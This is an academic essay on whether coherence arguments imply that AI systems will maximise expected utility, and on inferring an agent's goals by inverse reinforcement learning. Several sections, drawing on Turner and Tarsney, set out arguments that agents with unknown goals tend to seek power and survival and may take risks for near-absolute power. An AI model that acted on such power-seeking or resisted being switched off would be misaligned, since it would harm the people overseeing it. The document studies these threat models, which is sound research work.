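Yudkowsky (2017) defends the first premise in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with a series of examples. In one, a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer has a slice of mushroom and pays one cent to exchange it for pineapple. A waiter then offers to exchange the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. The customer accepts both offers and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. If the customer would pay a cent for every exchange, each cycle would cost three cents, and a customer who started with $10 could complete 333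 cycles and have one cent left.

An agent can also lose out by trading at inconsistent rates. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice bought two oranges for four apples each, then sold one for two apples and the other for three. She has lost three apples, whatever an orange is worth to her.

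Both examples attribute an end to the agent, as Mongin said of the usual defence of transitivity, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this. Someone who traded fruit because they enjoyed haggling would have lost nothing.

The independence axiom is harder to defend with a money pump. Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox in which most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet most prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Halving both chances is like tossing a coin to decide whether to play, so independence requires the same preference in both cases.

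Suppose a coin will be tossed. Heads pays nothing, and on tails a switch determines whether the person gets the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of five million. The switch is set to the million. Before the toss, the person pays a cent to move it, because they prefer a 45 per cent chance of five million to a 50 per cent chance of one million. If the coin lands tails, they prefer the certain million and pay another cent to move the switch back, which leaves them two cents worse off than if they had left it alone.

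This works only against people who don't plan ahead. A person who knows they would move the switch back has no reason to pay to move it in the first place, so they can avoid the loss and still violate independence.

The second premise also needs support. Omohundro argued that competition and natural selection put irrational agents at a disadvantage only where somebody is currently exploiting their irrationality. He argued that a machine able to inspect its own design would remove every weakness it could find, provided the repair didn't take too many resources. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser.

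AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what it would take for an agent to fix its own inconsistent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, be able to change its preferences, and see the loss as a reason to change them. An agent with circular preferences might conclude that losing money is good, since it liked every trade that led to the loss. The pizza customer could easily have too little to lose. If a dishonest waiter turns up once a year, the inconsistency costs three cents a year, which would justify almost no effort to fix it.

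Yudkowsky has a weaker version of the premise that avoids some of these difficulties. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, even for a very capable machine. But people would be unlikely to spot the remaining mistakes of a machine much cleverer than they are, so it would look consistent to them. Looking consistent would be enough for prediction if all the agents that did so also had something else in common.

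### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah denies that they do. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, starts from a policy $\pi$, which gives the action an agent takes after every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy at all, define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(h) = a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

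where $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the action. The agent then gains one point at every step by doing what it was going to do anyway.

Suppose a robot runs for four steps. At each step it can twitch, charge its battery or make a copy of itself, and its policy is to twitch whatever has happened. If $U$ is the number of times the robot twitches, then twitching at every step scores 4 and any other sequence of actions scores less. So the robot maximises $U$, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

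The formula needs a small change if the robot's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose the battery lasts four steps, or ten if the robot charges it. A robot that charged once and twitched nine times would earn 9 points, while one that only twitched would earn 4, so constant twitching would no longer be the best policy. Giving no points for any step after the first departure from the policy fixes this. A robot that twitches three times and then charges now earns only 3, so constant twitching is best again.

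The same method supplies a utility function for a robot that always chooses the action whose name begins with A, and for one that looks up its actions in a randomly filled table. If we know only that some utility function of this kind fits an agent, we can't predict anything it will do. Broome argued similarly that transitivity might rule out nothing if every option is labelled with the menu it appears on.

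A trader can't exploit the twitching robot either, because it never accepts a trade. Shah thinks it hardly makes sense to speak of exploiting it, since it has no preferences in the everyday sense. The robot could even be intelligent. It might contain an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many different results, without the model affecting its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines. He thinks they probably will build agents that pursue goals, and he objects only to deducing this from coherence.

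Calling an agent a utility maximiser predicts more if the agent stores a utility function and calculates with it. Shah expects such an agent to pursue goals most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and $U$ for an arbitrary policy is as complicated as the policy. But the coherence argument shows only that some function fits the behaviour. As with the two drinks machines, it doesn't show whether the agent stores one.

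### Utilities over states, and scarce resources

Restricting what utility can depend on can restore some predictive content. Suppose utility depends only on the state of the world at each moment, and that the state doesn't include a record of past actions. The twitching robot's arm can be up or down. If the robot values one position more, it should move its arm there and leave it. It can keep twitching only if it values both positions equally, and if movement uses up battery charge that it values, it shouldn't twitch at all.

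This restriction excludes too much. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to see Paris, but if we judge them only by where they end up, they have gone in a circle and lost money, just like the pizza customer. Keeping a promise is also hard to describe without mentioning the past. Shah concedes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more interesting when outcomes are states, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities are about states.

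Training may give us a good reason to expect AI systems to care about results. If developers score an agent on the results it produces, they will tend to discard agents that waste effort going in circles, including any that value going in circles for its own sake. This argument depends on how developers train the system, and would fail for one trained to follow a fixed procedure regardless of the results.

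John Wentworth, another AI researcher, objected that Shah's slogan, that all behaviour maximises expected utility, was misleading. Coherence theorems become informative once we specify which resources a system uses and what it uses them for. Yudkowsky's example is a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved more people with less money.

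If Robert never makes this sort of mistake, we can find a price per life that fits his choices. For example, he might accept everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuse everything that costs more, with exceptions when an option is too large for his remaining budget. Somebody who had seen him refuse to spend $600,000 to save one life could then predict that he won't spend $900,000 to save another.

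Wentworth thinks such cases are common, because limited resources are everywhere. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use its energy efficiently. A theorem applied to the bacterium might make a false prediction, and biologists would learn something from that too. Shah agreed that the theorems have content in cases like these. He was criticising the more abstract argument, which assumes only that a system is intelligent.

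Robert's case also shows that if we assume an agent is consistent, we can use some information about what he wants to work out much more about what he will do, but we have to supply that initial information. We assumed that Robert wants to save lives, values every life equally and doesn't want money for itself. If he values a ten-year-old's life at five times a seventy-year-old's, we need a different calculation. If he enjoys spending money on livers, his choices may be consistent even though they save fewer people.

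### Pressure on agents that already have preferences

Katja Grace makes two objections to Shah. The first is that he argues about what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely. Coherence might make some kinds of behaviour more common without ruling any out. The second is that an observer may be able to find a utility function for an agent that is internally inconsistent. If a twitching creature has real preferences that twitching doesn't serve, it has a reason to change.

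Her more realistic example is an assistant that manages someone's gym membership. It buys a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The member now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it prefers more money and a better membership, and weighs these differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards. Changing how it weighs them would change what it buys.

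Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we would expect the second to move once its couple settle their argument. Guala's holidaymaking family had a similar conflict and resolved it by going to both.

If agents do become more consistent, Grace expects their preferences to stay close to what they were. An agent that will trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball is likely to settle on a rate such as twelve. It is unlikely to start preferring its old sequence of trades for its own sake, or to acquire an unrelated goal. It will also waste less, so it should get more of what it already wanted. She therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence usually pushes agents to pursue their goals more effectively.

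This seems plausible for systems that start with ordinary preferences, which Grace thinks would probably be about things like money, points or clicks. But it doesn't address Shah's doubts, because his robot has no preferences to reform. Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that people still give inconsistent answers to the Allais problem after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

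### Counting the goals that favour an action

Alex Turner is more exact about when coherence matters. He asks how many ways of distributing a fixed set of utilities among outcomes would favour a given action.

Suppose a robot must enter either a closet, where it will stay, or a hall, from which it must go on to the kitchen or the garden. There are six ways to rank the three places where it could end up, without ties. The closet comes first in two of them, so the other four favour entering the hall. If we know nothing about the robot's preferences between these places, we should think it twice as likely to enter the hall as the closet, because the hall leaves more options open.

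If the robot's utility instead depends on everything it does, including which button it presses, there are four possible histories, two in the closet and two in the hall. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot is as likely to prefer the closet as the hall. Turner concludes that if utilities range over complete histories of actions and observations, we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from knowing that it is coherent. If they range over outcomes that some actions can reach and others can't, coherence may be evidence that the agent will try to stay alive and keep its options open.

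This largely reconciles Shah with his critics, because they had different kinds of utility function in mind. It also means the prediction depends on whether pressing a different dead button counts as a different outcome, which we can't determine from the robot's coherence.

### Agents that leave options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise instead. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to follow a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and completeness is one of its axioms. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites as the real argument for expected utility, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

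Other arguments of this kind restrict only beliefs. Suppose somebody gives heads a probability of 60 per cent and tails 70 per cent. They will value a bet that pays 0.8 apples either way at

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$$

apples, and so give up a whole apple for it. This is a good reason for probabilities to add up to one. It doesn't show that anyone must be able to rank law against music.

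Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump. For example, someone has an offer of a legal career with a raise, and has no preference between that and a career as a clarinettist. They give up the legal offer for the musical one. Then they receive an offer of the legal career without the raise. They have no preference between this and music either, so they might accept it and end up with a worse version of their original offer.

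Thornley points out that they don't have to accept. They can avoid the loss by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. After they give up law with a raise for music, they refuse law without the raise. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they didn't prefer law to music.

The rule never forces an agent to choose something it likes less if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose such an agent had turned down $A$ and now had to choose between $B$ and $C$, and that it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$. The rule would forbid $B$, because the agent prefers $A$ to $B$. But by transitivity the agent also prefers $A$ to $C$, so everything it could still get is worse than $A$, and if it had planned ahead it would never have turned $A$ down. If the agent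 doesn't know what offers are coming, Thornley adds, we can blame any loss on its ignorance and not on its preferences.

Shah replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of moves has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go back from the third to the first. Otherwise a trader could profit by leading it round the cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but answered that the theorem rules out only cyclic preferences. The theorem also assumes completeness, since an agent that can't compare two worlds may have no price for moving between them.

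Shah largely agreed about completeness, and said critics had already made much the same point by asking why an AI must have preferences at all. The remaining dispute was mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or only left an assumption unstated.

Thornley's claim that some capable agents don't maximise expected utility is compatible with Shah's claim that all behaviour maximises it, because Thornley and Shah describe the agent's options differently. Whether somebody who follows the rule accepts law without the raise depends on what they have already refused, so no single utility function over the careers captures their preferences. If we include earlier offers in the history, Shah's construction provides a utility function, but it is as uninformative as the twitching robot's.

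An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by following the rule, but this doesn't mean that AI systems will have such preferences. An agent can follow the rule only if it remembers its earlier offers, and developers might train an agent to rank everything for reasons unrelated to money pumps. But a forecast that assumes complete preferences needs one of these reasons to support that assumption.

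### Power and randomly drawn utilities

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is also sceptical of the coherence argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he therefore assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and asks what we can predict if we know nothing else about its goals. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. He represents our ignorance by drawing its utilities at random, under three conditions:

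- Symmetry: exchanging the utilities of different outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely.
- Regularity: no range of possible utilities has zero probability.
- Non-uniformity: the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all the outcomes.

Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more. Suppose an agent can go left and get $x$, or go right and choose between $x$ and $y$. If it prefers $y$, it goes right. If it prefers $x$, both directions are equally good, and Tarsney assumes that it picks at random. If the two preferences are equally likely and we ignore ties between $x$ and $y$, the agent goes right three times in four. He proves that an agent with random preferences is always more likely than not to choose the more powerful position in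 this sense, but isn't certain to.

An agent is almost certain to choose a stronger kind of power, the ability to move probability from any outcome to any other. Suppose an agent faces equal chances of three outcomes that it values at 1, 1/2 and 0, so its expected utility is 1/2. If it acquires a resource that lets it move a probability of 0.1 from the worst outcome to the best, it can raise its expected utility to 0.6. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes can gain in this way, whichever outcome it prefers.

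One could complain that this is true by definition, since power is just the ability to get what one wants. Tarsney quotes a similar warning from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. But Tarsney's results also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. If acquiring the resource carries a risk $p$ of getting the worst outcome for certain, the agent will still try when

$$(1-p) \times 0.6 > 0.5,$$

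that is, when the risk is below one in six.

Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because an agent that stays switched on can usually bring about the same outcome as being switched off by choosing to do nothing. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that both cases involve some idealisation, and that money and computing power require more, since few resources help with every goal.

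In real choices, one option seldom offers everything the other does and more. Somebody who takes a powerful job, for example, gives up a quiet life. Tarsney therefore tries comparing the range of lotteries each option offers while ignoring which outcomes they involve, but an agent is then not always more likely to choose the option with the larger range. In his counterexample, going up gives the outcomes $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with $o_1$ and $o_2$ exchanged, and the second is an extra option. But both shift probability from $o_1$ to $o_2$, so the agent goes down only if it prefers $o_2$ to $o_1$, which has a probability of one half.

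A random agent is again more likely to choose the more powerful position if the wider range extends beyond a relabelled copy of the narrower one in every direction. But no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney's proof, applied to four outcomes, shows why. One position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and have an equal chance of the other three. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

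| Agent | Expected utility if it eliminates one outcome | Expected utility if it favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's conditions allow either type to make up nearly all randomly drawn agents, so we need to know which type is more common to predict the choice.

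The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, whatever its utilities, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The theory is therefore most informative about an AI system with a good chance of overpowering everyone else, and less informative about one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. Even the first system may not seek power if the alternative is already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much.

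Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. If that aversion can be strong enough, no action can be predicted with certainty. He suggests that random agents might still tend to seek power, since without further information an intrinsic liking for power is as likely as an aversion to it. He leaves a full treatment for later work.

He doesn't claim that the utilities of real AI systems resemble random draws. Developers choose what to train a system to do, and even partial success makes some goals much more likely than others. Suppose they reward the robot in the two-room example for waiting in the closet. The six rankings of closet, kitchen and garden are then no longer equally likely, so the fact that four of them favour the hall is a poor guide to which door the robot will take.

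## Inferring an artificial agent's goals from its actions

Tarsney drew utilities at random because he assumed that we know nothing about what the agent wants. If we can watch the agent act, we may learn more about its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's reward function from a record of its actions. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for actions that maximize the reward.

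Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate inverse reinforcement learning to revealed preference in economics. Biologists have used it to study animals, and engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to describe. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skilled driver can use any reward that produces the same driving, but someone who wants to know what a system is trying to achieve needs the reward that matches its real goals.

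### The condition a reward must meet

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. The agent receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Earlier history doesn't affect what happens next, so a policy $\pi$ only has to give an action for each state. The value of following it from state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

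$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s').$$

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards make an observed policy optimal. We can write $V$ and $R$ as vectors with one entry per state, and $P_\pi$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. The equation becomes $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action would ever lead, on average, to a better next state. If $P_a$ gives the probabilities when the agent takes action $a$, this means that $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

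$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

We know everything here except $R$, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Any reward that is equal in all states, such as zero everywhere, satisfies them, because every policy then earns the same amount and the left side is zero.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. This is a sensible way to get an answer, but it assumes that the choices matter a great deal to the agent. It also assumes that the agent is optimising something. Krishnamurthy contrasts this with Afriat's theorem, which first provides a test of whether any utility function fits.

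### Moving a wall

Suppose a robot lives in a grid of four cells, with a wall between cells 1 and 3:

| Left | Right |
|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
| Cell 3 | Cell 4 |

At each step the robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Its discount factor is 0.9. We see it go from cell 1 to cell 2, then to cell 4, where it stays. When we put it in cell 3, it also goes to cell 4.

Let $r_1$ to $r_4$ be the rewards for a step spent in each cell. Staying in cell 4 forever is worth $r_4 + 0.9r_4 + 0.81r_4 + \ldots = 10r_4$. Under the robot's policy, cell 2 is then worth $r_2 + 9r_4$, cell 3 is worth $r_3 + 9r_4$, and cell 1 is worth $r_1 + 0.9r_2 + 8.1r_4$. The policy is optimal if the robot always moves to the most valuable cell it can reach, which comes down to three inequalities:

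$$r_4 \geq r_2, \qquad r_4 \geq r_3, \qquad 0.9r_4 + 0.1r_2 \geq r_1.$$

One reward that satisfies them gives 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Another is the same except that it gives −10 for cell 3, perhaps because the floor there is wet. Under either reward, the policy we saw is the only optimal one.

Now suppose we move the wall so that it separates cells 2 and 4. The robot can now reach cell 4 only through cell 3. Under the first reward, this route is worth 8.1, so the robot should take it. Under the second, the route is worth $0.9 \times (-10) + 8.1 = -0.9$, so the robot should stay away from cell 3 and get 0. We saw what the robot did in every cell of the old layout, but we still can't predict what it will do in the new one. The inequalities put no lower limit on $r_3$, because the robot never had a reason to enter cell 3 in the old layout. We had the same problem with the two cleaning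 robots, whose rankings agreed until the owner opened another room.

Watching the robot in the new layout would tell us more about $r_3$. If we already know that $r_4$ is 1 and that $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 0, we can infer that $r_3$ is at least −9 if the robot goes through cell 3, and at most −9 if it avoids it.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

Many rewards that fit the same behaviour are interchangeable. Doubling every reward changes nothing about what the robot should do, and neither does adding 5 to every reward in a process that never ends. A less obvious harmless change is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

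$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is 5 for cell 2 and 0 elsewhere. The robot then gets a bonus of 4.5 when it enters cell 2 and loses 5 when it leaves. If it leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to 4.5, which cancels the bonus. If it stays, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also add up to 4.5 after discounting. Passing through cell 2 is therefore no better or worse than before, wherever the walls are.

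In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data can and can't reveal about a reward. When several rewards fit the same data, they consider the ambiguity harmless if all of those rewards give the same result in the intended application. By this standard, most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment they came from.

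An inferred reward can fail when we use it in a different environment. Suppose a faulty lift takes a robot to the second or the third floor with equal chances. A reward of 1 for either floor has the same average as a reward of 11 for the second and −9 for the third, so we can't tell from the robot's use of the lift which reward it has. But if someone changes the lift so that it always stops at the third floor, the ride is worth 1 under the first reward and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whenever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, the inferred reward for that action could have any average there. This result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads, but a simpler reward that depends only on the current cell can also fail to transfer, as in the example of the robot in the grid.

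Mistakes can make an agent's reward easier to infer. Many methods assume that an agent is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning it chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$. Here $A(s,a)$ is the action's value minus that of the best available action, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses well. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions, the agent chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is better by 2. A perfect agent would choose the better action every time, so its choices would show which action is better but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare whole sequences of behaviour, as they do when giving feedback to train AI systems. Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, but only with unlimited data and if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

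Perfect choices between lotteries over sequences determine the total reward of each possible sequence, except for the zero point and unit of the reward scale, as we would expect from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the standard result that an expert's behaviour determines its reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem that also covers continuous states and actions. There too, behaviour does not determine the potential or the rewards for anything the agent has no chance of doing.

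Observing the agent under different conditions helps more. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that if an agent's choices are noisy in a particular way, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching it pursue the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Changing the discount factor helps because a bonus and a penalty that cancel at one discount factor don't cancel at another.

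The environments also have to differ in ways that reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that have the same features but different layouts. Teaching a system in one grid gives it a reward that works in both, but teaching it only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. When ambiguity remains, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* shows how to measure how much worse an application may perform because several rewards fit the data.

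### A wrong model of the agent

All these results assume that we know how the agent chooses actions based on its reward. Suppose a robot takes a prize one step away instead of a bigger one three steps away. If we assume that its discount factor is 0.9, we conclude that the bigger prize is worth at most 1.23 times as much to it as the nearer one. But if the robot is more impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, the bigger prize could be worth four times as much.

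People are even harder to model than robots. According to Skalse and Abate, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found otherwise. Researchers have tried building known biases into the model, and in one experimental comparison this reduced the errors in the inferred reward. But no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely right, so Skalse and Abate ask how much small errors in the model matter.

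For the standard models, even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Potential shaping helps to explain why. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9 but we think it is 0.91. We would treat a bonus of 910 for entering a cell and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later as harmless, because they cancel at 0.91. But for the robot, the penalty is worth only 900 when it enters, so it gains 10 from every visit. Scaling up the bonus and penalty together can make the error as large as we like.

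This is a worst case, and a method biased towards small rewards would be unlikely to infer such enormous ones. But that bias is another assumption about the agent, and we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the assumption is true.

### One policy, three agents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer who tries to infer both an agent's reward and its way of choosing can't separate the two from behaviour alone. They call the agent's way of choosing a planner. A planner $p$ turns any reward $R$ into a policy $p(R)$, and it includes all the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

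Suppose our robot heads for cell 4 by the shortest route, wherever we put the walls. At least three explanations fit:

- The robot is rational and wants to be in cell 4. Its reward is $R$.
- The robot is anti-rational and wants to avoid cell 4. Its reward is $-R$, but its planner always finds the policy that earns the least.
- The robot wants nothing. Its reward is zero, and its planner would produce this policy whatever the reward was.

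The second explanation works because the two reversals cancel. If we define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also give a version in which the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what its policy prescribes, which is essentially the reward function that Shah used for the twitching robot.

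Changing the environment could resolve some of the earlier ambiguities, but not this one. All three robots go to cell 4 in every layout, so we can't learn which one we have by moving walls.

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's actions is not enough to identify what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Given any explanation that fits, a short extra program can apply the planner to the reward to compute the policy, and another can turn that policy into a planner that ignores its reward. The explanation on which the agent wants nothing is therefore never much longer than the shortest one that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so the explanation that an agent wants something is about as simple as the explanation that it wants the opposite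 and always gets it wrong.

These results assume that the observer knows the environment and the entire policy, and that the programming language is reasonable. A perverse language could represent the intended explanation by a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the intended explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so an explanation has to settle many questions that the policy leaves open.

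The conjecture is plausible for humans, but it probably doesn't apply to the robot. "Take the shortest route to cell 4" is a short description, and the other two explanations are no simpler for being indirect. We still can't rule them out for being complex, because the anti-rational robot is only slightly more complicated than the rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider several changes to the measure of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't help, because the degenerate explanations can run almost as quickly as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help, because zero is the simplest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex could still allow other degenerate explanations that divide the complexity between the two.

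They propose adding what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Even a very weak assumption, such as that agents usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, would exclude the anti-rational robot. It is harder to find assumptions strong enough to separate a person's biases from their goals. Skalse and Abate report that an attempt to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into serious practical problems.

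The explanations all predict the same actions, so we don't need to choose between them if we only want to predict what the robot will do. The choice matters when somebody wants to help the robot or change it. If engineers replaced its planner with a rational one and kept its reward, the robot would still go to cell 4 under the first explanation, start to avoid it under the second, and have no reason to go anywhere in particular under the third.

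Looking inside an agent may tell us more about its goals than its actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose hand could be beaten by only one unlikely hand. Her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when the estimate is high or when it is low. But we would have to be sure that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, and in a brain we would have no labels to start from.

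With an AI system, we also know something about its training. If training has made a system good at a task, the system probably isn't trying to fail at it. That is a reasonable basis for a normative assumption, although it doesn't show that the system's goal is the reward it received in training.

### Deciding whether a system has goals

Inverse reinforcement learning always returns a reward, even for a system that wants nothing, so the result doesn't show that the system has goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behavior. For example, we can often predict a chess program's next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, even when tracing its circuits would be hopeless. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and contrasted it with the physical stance, which uses the laws of physics, and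 the design stance, which relies on what the system's parts are for.

*Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor and Shane Legg, 2018) shows how an observer can use Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that a system is a device with the hypothesis that it is an agent. The paper describes a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises.

We can apply a simplified version to the robot in the grid. Suppose we initially think the robot is equally likely to be an agent or a device. If it is an agent, its goal is one of the four cells, each equally likely, and it takes the shortest route. If it is a device, it has a table that gives one possible move for each cell, and every table is equally likely. With the wall in its first position, the robot has two options in cells 1 and 3 and three in cells 2 and 4, which makes 36 tables. The behaviour we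 saw had a probability of 1/4 if the robot is an agent and 1/36 if it is a device, so the odds are now 9 to 1 that it is an agent.

We then move the wall, and the robot again heads for cell 4 from every starting position. An agent with that goal would be certain to do this, while a device with a new random table for the new layout would have a 1 in 36 chance of doing so. The odds in favor of the goal therefore rise to 324 to 1.

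But suppose the robot stays in cell 1 because the floor in cell 3 is wet. None of the four goals fits its behaviour in both layouts, so we would conclude that it is certainly a device. To avoid this mistake, our list must include the goal of reaching cell 4 without getting wet. We can use the comparison to judge whether any goal on the list is worth attributing to the robot, but we have to draw up the list first.

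### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues ask how far a particular utility function helps to predict an agent's decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, summarise the idea as how well we can predict a decision by supposing that it optimises the utility function. For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, we can write the measure as

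$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta U(s,a)}.$$

The name stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The agent's real policy is $\pi$, and $U(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy $\pi_\beta$ is a prediction that gives higher probability to actions with higher utility, and more so as $\beta$ increases. The formula compares this prediction, at the best value of $\beta$, with a random guess that gives each action probability $1/n$.

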